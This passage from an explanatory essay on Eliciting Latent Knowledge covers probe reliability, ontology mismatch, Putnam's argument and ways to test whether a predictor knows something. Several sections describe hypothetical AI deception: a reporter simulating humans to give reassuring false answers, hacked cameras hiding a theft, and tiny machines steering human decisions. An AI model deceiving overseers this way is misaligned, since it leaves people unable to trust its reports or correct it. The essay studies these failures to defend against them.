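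*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the agreement covers which items are neighbours but not how far apart they are. Whether the overall layout converges is still open. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting for picking the best match among many layers can itself remove the signs of such convergence, so losing those signs after the correction doesn't prove there was no convergence.

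Even real agreement wouldn't establish what the models represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this with the disjunction problem in philosophy. If something inside an animal responds to horses and also to cows seen in the dark, it could represent either "horses" or "horses or cows in the dark". Similarly, two models could agree closely because they share the same mistaken or mixed category. In the vault, two predictors might both place a good fake among real diamonds. The two sets of neighbours would match perfectly, but neither would help the owner spot the fake.

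In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim defend the opposing view that human words won't be enough however much the models agree with one another. The experiments on games and orbits don't rule this out. Although "mine", "theirs" and "ellipse" are all familiar words, people knew the rules of both worlds in advance, and probes could find only concepts that somebody had already named. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, probing requires knowing what to look for. A concept with no human name would have gone unnoticed, or would have shown up only as a low score for every concept tested.

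On this evidence, networks trained on similar data probably group ordinary things in similar ways, and people will often have words for those groups. But ELK depends on unusual cases, such as the night of the perfect fake, and measures averaged over ordinary items provide little evidence about those cases. These measures also don't test the conditions that, according to *Natural Latents*, guarantee a translation exists.

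### How much of the answer the probe supplies

All these findings depend partly on probes, and a probe can work out the answer itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the nonlinear probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board in the first Othello experiment. The list of moves completely determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could compute the board perfectly from any activations that preserved the list, even if the network had never worked out which discs changed colour. Similarly, a probe could calculate the force of gravity in Liu and colleagues' simulations from the planet's position.

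The failure of the nonlinear probes on the random network suggests that they weren't computing the board from the moves entirely by themselves. This is only partial evidence, because training may also make the move list easier to use. Linear probes can do less of the computation themselves, since they can't multiply or follow rules, but restricting the probe doesn't settle how complicated a translation may be before it computes the answer instead of reading it from the network. Interventions like those on Othello-GPT's board are stronger evidence. However, Liu and colleagues relied on probes alone for the force, and Cao and colleagues left for future work whether the signs of illegal moves they found affect Othello-GPT's predictions.

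Even linear probes can score well by using clues in the input. Garg examined probes that seemed to show Llama 2 infers a user's age, gender, education and social status. The probes were right 94–98% of the time, but a simple classifier using only the wording of the conversations scored 92–98%. The conversations came from models playing users with these attributes, and the wording revealed the attributes. Llama 2 may still represent its users' attributes, but these scores can't show that it does.

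Garg's results on truth are closer to what ELK needs. Earlier researchers had trained linear probes to tell true statements from false ones. For statements about which of two numbers is larger, a classifier that saw only the wording was right 97–99% of the time, so a probe could score well on them without detecting truth. But probes trained on these statements also recognised correct translations from Spanish to English with 97% accuracy, while the wording classifier did no better than chance. The probes had picked up something in the model related to truth in both subjects.

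Other transfers worked less well. The researchers trained probes on statements about which country a city is in, then tested them on the same statements with "not" inserted, which makes every true statement false and every false one true. Accuracy was 75% in a model with 13 billion parameters but only 37%, worse than guessing, in one with 70 billion. When the training data also included negated statements about cities, the probes scored 96% and 99% on negated statements about translations. Without those examples, the larger model's probe had learned to detect something that matched truth in the training data but often gave the wrong answer for statements containing "not".

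## Chairs, strawberries, miasma and tiny machines: the border cases

The experiments on trained networks mostly involved questions with definite answers, such as whether an Othello disc is black or white, or whether a word starts with S. Everyday concepts are looser, and a predictor whose concepts differ from ours may describe situations in which nobody is sure how to apply ours. In an appendix to their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues use several of these border cases to explain what they want from an honest answer, though they think research on ELK should mostly ignore such cases.

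In each case the predictor and the people describe the same situation differently:

| Case | The predictor's description | People's description | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chair | Fields that change constantly | A rigid object that stays as it is | Is this the chair I sat on a minute ago? |
| A strawberry made from scratch | A pattern of atoms | A fruit that grows on a plant | Is that really a strawberry? |
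| Flu after a party | A virus that changes how cells behave | Miasma, or bad air | Was there miasma at the party? |
| A number picked at random | Tiny machines acting on a neuron | Chance | Why did Bob say "seven"? |
| The capital of France | A tiny machine working out the answer | Bob remembers it | Why did Bob say "Paris"? |

### The same chair

Suppose first that nobody has touched the chair. The predictor may have no variable that stayed the same over the past minute, but Christiano and colleagues still want the reporter to answer "yes" when asked whether it is the same chair. In people's picture of the world, the chair at 7:06 looks practically identical to the one at 7:05 because it is the same chair.

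Now suppose that someone secretly replaced the chair at 7:05 with a carefully matched copy. The reporter would be unambiguously wrong to say that the same chair had been there all along and looked the same because nothing had happened to it. That answer would be just as wrong if the swap relied on principles that people don't understand.

In a third version, someone replaces the whole chair between 7:05 and 7:06, one tiny piece at a time. People could reasonably disagree about whether the result is the same chair, as philosophers have long disagreed about the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its parts over many years. But it's plainly false that nothing happened to the chair. The ship keeps looking the same because people who repair ships tend to choose parts like the old ones. Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to distinguish the possible reasons why the ship looks the same,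 and don't much care whether it is the same ship.

In these cases, there may be no definite answer to whether something is the same thing, even when it is clear whether it looks the same because nothing happened to it. So even if a diamond's atoms have been slowly replaced, a reporter's answer that the diamond has simply been sitting there is wrong.

The rule still leaves some borderline cases. Any chair loses a few atoms in a minute, so "nothing happened" can only mean nothing beyond what chairs normally undergo, and someone could construct cases in between. But those cases would have to involve very slight interference, and a thief has to interfere a great deal to get the diamond.

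### Other explanations for the same footage

The chair stands in for something more important. Suppose the predicted footage shows people who look safe and seem to be living as they want to. The ordinary story is that the AI met their needs and protected them, they carried on with their lives, and working sensors recorded it. Christiano and colleagues list other histories that would produce the same footage:

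- The data doesn't come from the camera.
- The camera's photodetectors have failed.
- The camera works but points at a moving picture of a person.
- The camera films human-shaped automata.
- The camera films real people, but they are actors trained to look happy.
- The camera films the original people, but tiny computers control some of their neurons.

The list is incomplete, and its later entries strain human concepts more than its earlier ones. Nobody would mistake a moving picture for a living person once they knew what it was. People could argue at length about whether someone is still herself when a computer controls a tenth of her neurons, but the ordinary story is false in both cases.

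All these histories require somebody to do extra work to make things look normal, which nobody has to do in the ordinary story. A screen in front of the camera could show almost anything, so it shows people going about their business only if someone has made it do so. Computers that control a person's neurons could produce much stranger behaviour than her own, so she seems normal only because whoever runs them is imitating her.

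When the ordinary story is false, the reporter has to reject it but doesn't have to describe what really happened. If kidnappers replaced a man with a double, Christiano and colleagues would accept the answer that he looks the same as yesterday by chance, since this rules out the ordinary story. That makes the task easier when concepts differ, because the true history may involve technology people have no words for, while the ordinary story uses only familiar words. But if the predictor tracks fields, the reporter still has to identify the chair among them, so it may remain unclear whether the predictor's latent knowledge includes the answer.

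The breaker's job also becomes harder, because the breaker has to show that the reporter concealed something that matters, such as which of these histories took place. Showing that the reporter left something out isn't enough, since any reporter that uses human concepts will leave something out.

### A strawberry without a plant

Suppose people ask an AI to create a strawberry on a plate from scratch. Christiano and colleagues don't expect ELK to settle whether the result is really a strawberry, because the human concept doesn't specify which patterns of atoms count. They propose to keep asking for the reason behind each answer:

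1. *Why does the camera show a strawberry?* Perhaps because there is one on the plate, but that is the unclear part.
2. *Why is there a strawberry on the plate?* Normally, someone picked it from a strawberry plant. If the AI assembled it by some alien process, the best explanation in human terms may be that the atoms came together by chance, or that something happened which people can't understand. That is clearly a different answer.
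3. *Why is the plant a strawberry plant?* The AI might have made a new organism with the right DNA, and people might not know what to call it. But an ordinary strawberry plant grew from a seed of another strawberry plant.

We can use the questions to trace the object back to a plant that was alive before the AI did anything unusual, and there is no doubt what that plant was. So the method examines where the object came from, while other approaches might try to learn which arrangements of atoms are strawberries. Christiano and colleagues hope to use a similar method to check that human reflection is still working properly.

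This replaces the original question with another that can be too strict. An assembled strawberry might match a grown one in every way anyone cares about and still fail. That hardly matters to an owner who can get a strawberry from a garden, but it would matter to someone who needs a new kind of medicine that no ordinary process can make.

### Flu, miasma and a poisoner

Chairs and strawberries exist, even if the concepts have blurred edges, but miasma doesn't. In the miasma example, people believe that it causes flu, while the predictor represents the viruses that actually do. Christiano and colleagues say they would never accept a question about miasma as a convincing counterexample to a method, because people's picture of it isn't rich enough to support unambiguous statements. Deciding what the reporter should say would be a problem for philosophy, not machine learning. They still describe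 the answers they would intuitively want.

If ten people fall ill after a party and miasma is the only explanation anyone has for an outbreak like this, the reporter should say that miasma was present. Something real causes these outbreaks and allows people to make confident judgements about them, so it is reasonable to let their word "miasma" refer to it.

In a second version, a bioterrorist finds the guest list and poisons everyone on it. People see the same pattern and again infer miasma, but now the reporter should say there was none, because the poisoner reproduced the pattern without its usual cause. A human simulator would answer "yes" in both versions, because people would.

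The first answer becomes less clear if the guests move to another house and go on infecting one another there. If "miasma" refers to whatever causes such outbreaks, it has moved with them, but if it refers to something in the air of a particular place, as people also believe, then perhaps it was never there. Philosophers have several accounts of what the terms of a failed theory refer to, and these accounts give different answers in cases like this. In the poisoner case, we can still say definitely that the usual cause of outbreaks didn't cause this one, whatever people decide to call that cause.

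### Why Bob said "seven" and why he said "Paris"

The last two cases involve a man called Bob, whose brain contains tiny machines that people know nothing about. Alice asks him to pick a random number between 1 and 10, and he says "seven". The machines had altered the electrical field in one of his neurons, which eventually led to his answer. Christiano and colleagues would accept a reporter that attributed his answer to randomness. People expect no further explanation of such a choice, and they don't understand the detailed chemistry of neurons any better than the machines.

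Then Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". This time people can explain his answer by saying that he knows the capital and tends to answer honestly. This explanation corresponds to a real process in his brain, even if nobody knows how that process works. Now suppose someone has replaced that part of his brain with a machine that works out the answer and makes his neurons produce it. A reporter that says Bob gave this answer because he learned it in school is then unambiguously wrong.

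The machines interfere in both cases, but people already believed more about how remembering works than about how picking at random works. "He picked it at random" implies so little about Bob's brain that the machines hardly contradict it, while "he remembered it" is false because his brain has been hollowed out. Which cases are clear therefore depends on human knowledge as well as on the predictor. If neuroscientists had a detailed theory of how people pick numbers, the first case could become as clear as the second.

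It also means that narrow elicitation may fail to reveal a brain full of tiny machines, as long as the machines only affect choices that seem random anyway. Christiano and colleagues accept this, although the most serious objection to their approach comes from it.

### Older work that put the edge cases first

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had studied differing concepts for years before ARC did, under the name *ontology identification*. *ARC's first technical report* describes its core difficulty as closely related to that problem. Christiano and colleagues credit the MIRI researchers and considered calling their report "narrow ontology identification". The older work dealt more with goals than with questions, and it gave much more attention to edge cases.

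The earliest account Christiano and colleagues know of is de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). De Blanc considers an agent that replaces its picture of the world after somebody has defined its goal in terms of the old one. For example, an agent might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, where temperature depends on how atoms move. If it adopts a quantum picture with no clearly defined atoms, it can no longer tell how well it is meeting that goal.

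De Blanc's solution is to search for a map φ from the new states to the old ones, along with a map φ⁻¹ in the other direction. Both may return probabilities instead of a single state. Let T₀ and T₁ be tables giving the probability of each next state after a certain action, in the old and new models, and let A₀ and A₁ give the probability of each sensor reading. The maps should make

T₁ ≈ φ⁻¹T₀φ and A₁ ≈ A₀φ

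as nearly exact as possible. The first condition says that translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of the action there and translating the result back should give about the same prediction as the new model. The second says that the translated state should lead to the same sensor readings. De Blanc also imposes the corresponding conditions in the opposite direction, so that each model can stand in for the other.

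The example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four locations. It wants to stand at the right-hand end, and it can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The best map that de Blanc's program found in ten runs was:

| New location | Old location |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
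| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The middle location is a border case, which the map splits almost evenly between two candidates. This does no harm because neither candidate is the agent's goal. As expected, the right end has a value of 1 and every other location has a value of 0. If the goal had been the second location from the left, the middle would have had a value of about 0.5. Even then, the agent could have gone to new location 2, which would have had a value of 1, without deciding how to classify the middle.

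De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and offers it to start a discussion. It does well on the border case in the corridor, but Christiano and colleagues think it would fail on a hacked camera, a case that everyone agrees is clear. Mapping a perfectly hidden robbery to "quiet night" reproduces the human model's predictions, so the search would favour the indirect map.

*Ontology identification problem*, a later article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, addresses the edge cases directly. It returns to the imaginary agent that makes as much diamond as possible. The agent's designers define diamond as carbon atoms that are each bound to four other carbon atoms. Once the agent learns that atoms have nuclei, it has to decide whether to count carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons.

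The article compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People are used to valuing whole human minds. When they learn that minds have parts, they have to decide how to treat an animal that has only some of them, such as empathy without complex language. Knowing every fact about the animal's brain would not settle the question, so anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions is making a moral decision.

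Arbital suggests that the agent should ask its programmers about such ambiguities instead of acting on a weighted average of the possible meanings. But an agent that can no longer find carbon atoms in its picture of the world might have the same trouble finding its programmers. One commenter on the article doubted this, since whatever method first taught the agent what a programmer is could presumably teach it again under the new physics. The article also considers separating the two problems, much as ARC later did. The agent would first learn to recognise at least ordinary carbon, and somebody would deal with the other isotopes afterwards.

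*MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, by Soares and Fallenstein, gives another example. Suppose people train an agent on many scenes of happy humans labelled "good" and suffering humans labelled "bad". The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good, and the agent might then build large numbers of simple animatronic figures that mimic happiness. Soares and Fallenstein want a system that notices what its training data leaves open and asks its operators about it. The system would also need to judge which gaps matter, because people care far more about whether the figures are human than about whether there is a breeze.

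ARC's alternatives to the ordinary story include similar figures, automata built to look like people. The older work uses them to illustrate how hard it is to specify what people value. ARC avoids that question by asking about the past. If automata have replaced the people who were there yesterday, those people did not simply carry on with their lives, and a reporter that says they did is wrong regardless of how anyone values automata.

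Other researchers still regard the unclear cases as the main problem. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, discuss how to safely extend a concept defined in one context to a more general one. They call the underlying difficulty, in which concepts shift as the world changes, *model splintering*. One of them, Stuart Armstrong, described the range of cases in an AXRP interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). They run from a car painted a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to extreme changes of ontology, where it is not clear what to do. Armstrong sees the subject as, in a sense, the centre of alignment. Christiano and colleagues describe model splintering as the other half of ontology identification. They deliberately set it aside because it starts from a partial translation that would already be good enough for narrow elicitation.

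### Can the unclear cases wait?

They set it aside partly for reasons of research method, but they also argue that narrow elicitation may be all that safety requires. If the world is going well, they say, nobody should need unfamiliar concepts to establish that people are safe. By the time it is ambiguous whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong, so the AI never has to answer correctly in an ambiguous case.

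This is part of a larger plan for using the answers. A person would judge only what happens to her over the next day or so. She might compare her future self tomorrow if the AI locks the door with her future self if it doesn't, and find that one of them missed a meal. She would then let the version she trusts more make further decisions. That version would choose a successor in the same way, and so on, until the decisions reached people wise enough to settle questions we can't yet answer, such as whether some alien form of life has moral value. Meanwhile, the AI would keep people safe and preserve their options. Each step needs only everyday facts about whether someone has eaten, is injured, or is really the person she appears to be.

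The plan could gradually go wrong if each person chose slightly badly. Christiano and colleagues consider that risk unavoidable, because people already make daily choices that affect who they become.

The corridor shows why the argument is attractive. An agent that can reach a clearly good state doesn't need to know the value of a doubtful one, although it does need to recognise that the state is doubtful. In the SmartVault, the planner searches for plans that get a reassuring answer from the reporter. Suppose the reporter is right in every clear case but answers arbitrarily in unclear ones. If it answers "yes, they are alive and well" about people whose brains are half machine, the search may select a plan that leaves people in that state.

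Asking whether the ordinary explanation is true helps to close this gap. If machines have replaced half of people's neurons, "Are these people well?" may have no clear answer, but the answer to "Are they well because they simply went on with their lives?" is clearly no. The argument for ignoring unclear cases is therefore much stronger if people can ask about causes as well as outcomes. Training a reporter to distinguish one explanation from another is a separate technical problem.

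But the argument is too strong as a general claim. It is often unclear whether a person is happy, even on an ordinary day, and families disagree about whether a relative with mild dementia is well. The argument works better for "alive" than for "happy", and better for unusual changes an AI's plan would cause than for uncertainties people already live with.

Caution can also rule out good plans. A treatment that repaired brain damage with artificial neurons would depart from the ordinary story but might be very good for the patient. Someone who rejected every such plan would lose that benefit, at least until people understood enough to judge it. Christiano and colleagues assume that people can accept this delay, and that keeping people safe is fairly easy even while their AI competes for resources.

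### Tiny machines that influence what people decide

Christiano raised the main objection himself in his 2021 post on mismatched world-models. Suppose the AI's plan involves building tiny machines for which people have no concept. A correct translation into human terms leaves the machines out, so people appear to be in control, although computers made from the machines are determining the future. People may get reassuring answers when they ask whether they are in control, or whether they are safe and free to think things through as they want to, even while the machines are influencing their conclusions.

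The problem with Bob's "seven" is now much more serious. "Chance" might be an acceptable explanation for any single time the machines affect somebody's brain, but the harm comes from thousands of such events that all push in one direction.

Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem but came to think it was probably manageable. If people stay safe and deliberate well while their AI keeps their options open, they will eventually learn about the machines and decide what to do about them, so they don't need to understand them today. The machines are therefore a lasting danger mainly if they corrupt that deliberation, which they can do only through effects that people can describe.

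Suppose tiny machines bias apparently random events in people's brains so that people eventually choose to make as many paperclips as possible. People can understand the claim that these events favour paperclips without knowing how the machines work. To use invented figures, if the machines raise the chance of one option from 50% to 51%, nobody could detect the bias from a single choice. Over 40,000 choices, though, people would pick that option about 400 more times than expected, whereas chance alone typically causes a deviation of about 100. People might not know which option leads to more paperclips, but an AI that caused the bias, or that understands enough to prevent it, would know.

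The AI might know about the machines without having worked out what they will do in several decades. Christiano replies that if it is using them to cause trouble, or can stop them, it must be doing some kind of abstract reasoning about their long-term effects, and people need access to that reasoning. If the computers made of tiny machines do the reasoning instead, the AI must either reason about why their decisions will have certain effects or simulate them in detail, and people could try to translate the knowledge from there. He grants that this may be very hard, but the difficulty would no longer come from the difference in concepts.

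This is the reasoning behind his tentative conclusion that events people can't understand matter only through consequences they can understand. It depends on people having help from an AI as capable as the one causing the trouble. It also doesn't address consequences that people can understand but wouldn't recognise as harm. For example, people can understand the prediction that they will decide to make paperclips, but once they have decided, the decision will seem to them like something they have learned, and they may see nothing to object to.

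### A remedy outside narrow elicitation

Christiano and colleagues concede in the later report that narrow elicitation generally doesn't cover subtle manipulation. Their examples range from a skilled talker who leads someone to a position she wouldn't really endorse to a virus that gradually changes her values and has few visible symptoms. ELK should distinguish a future in which people are dead but the camera shows happy faces from one in which they really are safe, for reasons they don't understand. But it doesn't distinguish random noise from a clever plan that works for reasons they don't understand.

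A more ambitious form of ELK could warn people about such influences, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that the methods in their report could achieve it. They rely instead on successful manipulation being rare unless someone selects for it. Suppose a brilliant marketer shows a woman a ten-second advertisement, and five years later she decides to devote her life to making paperclips. She could watch her whole future beforehand and see nothing wrong with how she reached that decision. But before seeing the advertisement, she had no strong preference between it and a thousand other advertisements. If almost all the others lead to futures where she thinks devoting a life to paperclips is a waste, the AI can give the one exception very little weight. Neither she nor the AI has to know how the advertisement worked, or even that it was manipulative.

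They also want someone outside a future to judge it. Otherwise the AI could do well by making future people easy to please, which may be simpler than serving them.

Averaging over possible futures would protect people from a manipulator only if the AI considered what the manipulator could have done differently. It may be impossible to extract those alternatives from the AI, even if it reasons about them. Christiano and colleagues think this could remain an open problem even after someone solves narrow ELK.

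The average can also be wrong when there is no manipulator. People are adapted to a certain atmosphere. Suppose that slightly different mixtures of gases would drive them mad, too gradually for an observer to notice. If the AI imagines many possible atmospheres, most of the resulting people are mad, and the sane ones who breathe normal air look like exceptions. Christiano and colleagues would therefore favour conditions similar to those in which people have always lived, rather than whatever would happen by default, because the default may already include someone else's manipulation.

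They describe all this as their best current guess and expect it to need much more work. They claim only that it is plausible enough that nobody should reject an ELK method just because it can't detect subtle manipulation.

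## When several translations fit the same predictor

The border cases were hard because human words didn't clearly apply to them, but trouble can also arise with an ordinary question like "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" Two translations of the predictor's state may agree on every night so far and give opposite answers tonight. If nothing makes one of them the correct translation, it is unclear whether the predictor knows that the diamond is gone. One objection in the online discussion of ELK, based on formal logic, is that rival translations are very easy to find.

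### Cheap truth

In logic, an *interpretation* of a language specifies a collection of objects, called the domain. It assigns an object from the domain to each name and a set of those objects to each predicate. "The diamond is hard" is true under an interpretation if the object assigned to "the diamond" belongs to the set assigned to "hard". An interpretation is a *model* of a set of sentences if it makes every sentence in the set true. This use of "model" is unrelated to its use for trained networks.

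We can treat the raters' answers as the set of sentences and the parts of the predictor's network as the domain. A reporter that translates must link words to parts of the network, and training rewards links that make the raters' answers true. The intended interpretation links "diamond" to whatever represents the diamond. But a scrambled interpretation could link it to the predictor's representation of an egg and get the same score, if it also changed the meanings of the other words to fit.

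The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* explains that, by the completeness theorem, every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has a model, which is an interpretation that makes them all true. (First-order logic is the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", and a set is consistent if nobody can derive a contradiction from it.) For simple answers we don't need the theorem. If the raters' answers describe 50 different things without using "all" or "some", we can pick any 50 neurons and let each thing's name refer to a different one. We can then let "is on the pedestal" apply to exactly the neurons that stand for things the raters said were on the pedestal. If we treat the other predicates the same way, all the answers are true, whatever the neurons do. This is *cheap model-theoretic truth*, which anyone can get by choosing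 the interpretation after seeing the answers.

A reporter must use one rule across many nights, but many different rules can fit the same labels. Suppose the predictor's internal state is different on each of 20 nights, and raters have labelled 12 of them. Because no state repeats, any way of assigning "yes" and "no" to the 20 nights is a function of the state. So 2⁸ = 256 functions fit all the labels, one for each possible combination of answers on the other eight nights, including one that gets all eight right and one that gets all eight wrong.

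More labels and a preference for simple reporters would rule out most of these functions, since most are little more than lists. Checking the reporter's logic helps less, because an interpretation that makes a set of sentences true also makes everything that follows from them true. A scrambled dictionary therefore passes any test that asks only for the consequences of earlier answers. A reporter could even predict what people would say and then construct an interpretation that makes it true. Its answers would always agree with its dictionary, but it would be as easy to fool as the human simulator. Speakers of either language can correct a translation between French and English, but here corrections come only from the human side.

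### Putnam's argument

The objection goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who argued in *Models and Reality* (1980) that our theories and observations together do not determine what our words refer to. He was arguing against metaphysical realism, according to which even the best theory people could ever have might be false.

The easiest version of the argument shuffles objects around. In the example that PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument* gives, the word "cat" might apply to cherries. To adapt this to the vault, let π be a rule that exchanges the diamond with a cherry in the owner's kitchen and leaves everything else alone. Each name that referred to x now refers to π(x), and each predicate R becomes a new predicate R\*, where

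R\*(π(x)) is true exactly when R(x) is true.

"The diamond is on the pedestal" is now about the cherry. But "on the pedestal" has also changed meaning, and now applies to the cherry exactly when the diamond is on the pedestal. Every sentence keeps its truth value.

Putnam's own argument keeps the observations fixed:

1. Take an ideal theory that fits every observation and has a name for each observable thing.
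2. The theory is consistent, so it has a model.
3. Replace the model's stand-ins for observable things with the things themselves, and adjust the predicates to match. The words for what people can observe now apply correctly to those things.
4. The rest of the model, which interprets words such as "electron", may consist of anything that makes the theory true.

Such a model satisfies every constraint from theory and observation, and Putnam asks what else could make a model the intended one. If only sense impressions count as observations, even "cat" and "dog" mean different things in different models.

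The predictor receives footage, so the diamond is as theoretical for it as an electron is for us. Putnam raised the same puzzle about psychologists' comparison of the brain to a computer with an inner language, called "mentalese". A program for using this language refers only to what is inside the machine, so it is unclear how the symbols could come to stand for anything outside.

One natural reply is that causes connect words to things, since cats cause people to say "cat" and cherries don't. Putnam responded that a theory of causes is just more theory. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism*, causality then becomes one more relation open to interpretation. The philosopher David Lewis gave a different reply. *Putnam's Paradox* (van Fraassen, 1997) describes him as dividing classes of things into natural and arbitrary ones. The word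 "diamond" is more likely to mean diamonds, which form a natural class, than "the diamond on weekdays and the cherry at weekends", which picks out an arbitrary one.

Putnam's response is weaker against ELK than against a general theory of meaning. Researchers can test a translation by changing an activation and seeing how the forecast changes, without adding sentences about causes to the predictor's vocabulary. Their own word "cause" keeps its ordinary meaning throughout. Someone could doubt that "cause" has an ordinary meaning, but that doubt would apply equally to what the owner means by "diamond", and we couldn't expect any method for reading networks to remove it. According to PhilPapers, Putnam didn't accept such radical doubt and used it as an argument against metaphysical realism. In practice, researchers still have to state the requirements for a good translation, and several translations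 may meet them.

Christiano and colleagues face this problem when they consider a way to simplify the honest reporter. If the predictor reasons about quarks, a person might say that a diamond is some configuration of quarks that is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the Earth's mantle. The reporter would contain only a description of a family of functions, and would search the family for one that fits these facts. Putnam discusses a similar tradition, which he names after Frank Ramsey, in which theoretical terms refer to whatever makes the theory true. But the human simulator also fits what people believe about diamonds, so the family has to exclude it. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether a suitable family exists.

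### Matching causes, histories and forecasts

Several proposals add requirements that a scrambled interpretation would be less likely to meet. In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski considers matching causal structure. In a computer model of a hurricane, a change in air pressure at one point spreads through the model much as it would spread through the storm. If all models worked like this, researchers could find the hurricane in a predictor by looking for parts that affect one another as people believe the parts of a hurricane do. The representation of an egg would be a poor match for "diamond" because thieves don't affect it in the way people believe they affect diamonds. People may be wrong about the causes, so Demski suggests averaging the mismatch over several causal theories, weighted by how probable people consider them.

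But reasoning often runs in the opposite direction to causation. A predictor that sees a broken window may infer that a thief came in, so inside the predictor, the belief about the window affects the belief about the thief. Demski gives the example of a predictor that uses a Bayes net. If the predictor runs the net forward from causes to effects, its computation resembles the events. If it starts with a guess about every variable and keeps revising the guesses to fit one another, the resemblance disappears, although the net describes the same world. Structure also can't distinguish between things that share it. Without labels, a diagram of the solar system could pass for an old-fashioned diagram of an atom.

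Demski then tries asking what the predictor would expect if things were different. The reporter has to modify the predictor's state as if, for example, somebody had moved the diamond to a shelf, then answer further questions from the modified state without a reminder of the change. This defeats a simple human simulator, which has no way of knowing about the shelf. However, a slightly cleverer reporter could write a note, "diamond on shelf", in part of the predictor's state and later simulate a person who believes the note. This reporter would look suspicious because it would consult the same place for every question, but Demski leaves open whether this pattern could be used to repair the proposal.

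When several translations fit a representation's present role, its history may help decide between them. "Neptune" refers to a planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and others have passed the name on. Researchers could similarly record when a representation first appears during training and which examples produced it, then follow how it changes. Suppose two representations in the finished predictor both track whether the diamond seems to be safe. If one formed while the training footage still showed an empty building, it can't have started as a record of what a guard believes. The network would also be simpler early in training, so people might understand it then and update their understanding as training continued.

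This approach has a gap that Putnam noticed in the theory of names he and Saul Kripke had developed. The theory explains how people preserve a reference once somebody has singled out the thing to be named, but not how anyone singles it out in the first place. In a network, the training examples have to single out the concept, but footage of real diamonds fits both "diamonds" and "things that look like diamonds". Later training may also change what a representation tracks. If the predictor reorganised many of its concepts at once, researchers might no longer be able to trace the original representation.

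The proposal of de Blanc, which translated between corridors of four and five locations, matches the two models' predictions, an idea that computer scientists call *bisimulation*. De Blanc wanted the translation to ignore labels and to be nearly one-to-one when the models are nearly the same. He measured the mismatch between two probability distributions p and q by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

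D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

which is zero when they are equal and large when q gives a low probability to something that p makes likely. His program adjusted the translations to reduce the total mismatch over all actions and sensor readings. In the corridor, translating either of the two old middle locations into the new model and back returned the same location with a probability of about 0.85. He noted that the method would take too much computation for large models.

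Christiano and colleagues object that this score favours translating a hacked camera as an ordinary night, and some invented figures show why. Let X be a state in which a thief has hacked the camera so that it still shows a diamond. The predictor correctly models this hack as stable, so it gives a probability of 0.99 that the camera will still show a diamond in a minute. People would also give 0.99 for a real diamond on its pedestal, but they think a hack has a 0.5 probability of failing within a minute.

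| Translation of X | People's probability that the camera still shows a diamond | Mismatch with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | 0.99 | 0 |
| Hacked camera | 0.50 | 0.99 ln(0.99/0.50) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.50) ≈ 0.64 |

The false translation scores better because people are wrong about how stable the hack is. If they knew, the two translations would tie. De Blanc's score covers every action, so an action that exposed the hack, such as sending someone in to weigh the stone, would count against the false translation. The objection is therefore strongest when no available check would expose the tampering, which is when people need ELK.

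### Whether the predictor does any of the work

Researchers who interpret networks by hand face the same choice between translations. Christiano and colleagues expect them to compare their interpretations of different parts of a network and judge which is least likely to describe a concept they invented rather than found. Researchers can make that judgement more precise by using computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require.

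Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses an argument that a waterfall can play chess. Physics takes each of the waterfall's n possible initial states sᵢ to a different final state tᵢ. For any rule σ that rearranges the numbers from 1 to n, we can label sᵢ as i and tᵢ as σ(i), and under those labels the waterfall computes σ. If σ describes good chess moves, the waterfall plays chess. Philosophers have used this to argue that what a computation means always depends on an outside observer. A translation of a neural network's states can likewise be true only because we chose the labels to make it true.

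Aaronson replies that to use the waterfall to choose a move, someone would need an efficient way to turn a chess position into a state of the waterfall, and another to turn the final state into a move. Any procedure that did this would almost certainly solve the chess problem itself and make no essential use of the water. He conjectures that for every chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and needs similar time and memory.

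Complexity theorists had already faced the same difficulty. They compare problems using *reductions*, which solve one problem with the help of a solver for another. Suppose we call a problem "hardest" among those that computers can solve in a reasonable time if every other problem in the group reduces to it. If the reduction itself may take a reasonable time, every problem in the group qualifies, because the reduction can ignore the solver and solve the problem directly. Theorists therefore restrict reductions to much weaker methods, such as ones that use very little memory. Aaronson concludes that two computations are equivalent in an interesting sense only if we can translate between them with methods too weak to solve either problem.

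We can apply the same test to a reporter by comparing how much computation two reporters need to answer correctly, one given the predictor's internal state and the other given only the planned actions and the footage, including the forecast footage. If the first needs about as much as the second, the knowledge isn't in the predictor. Suppose a predictor tracks 10¹³ atoms. Checking each atom once to see whether the diamond's carbon is on the pedestal takes about 10¹³ steps, while recalculating the whole night at a billion successive moments would take about 10²². If there were no quicker method, the predictor would have done nearly all the computation, and we could reasonably say it knew where the diamond was even if it had no variable for diamonds.

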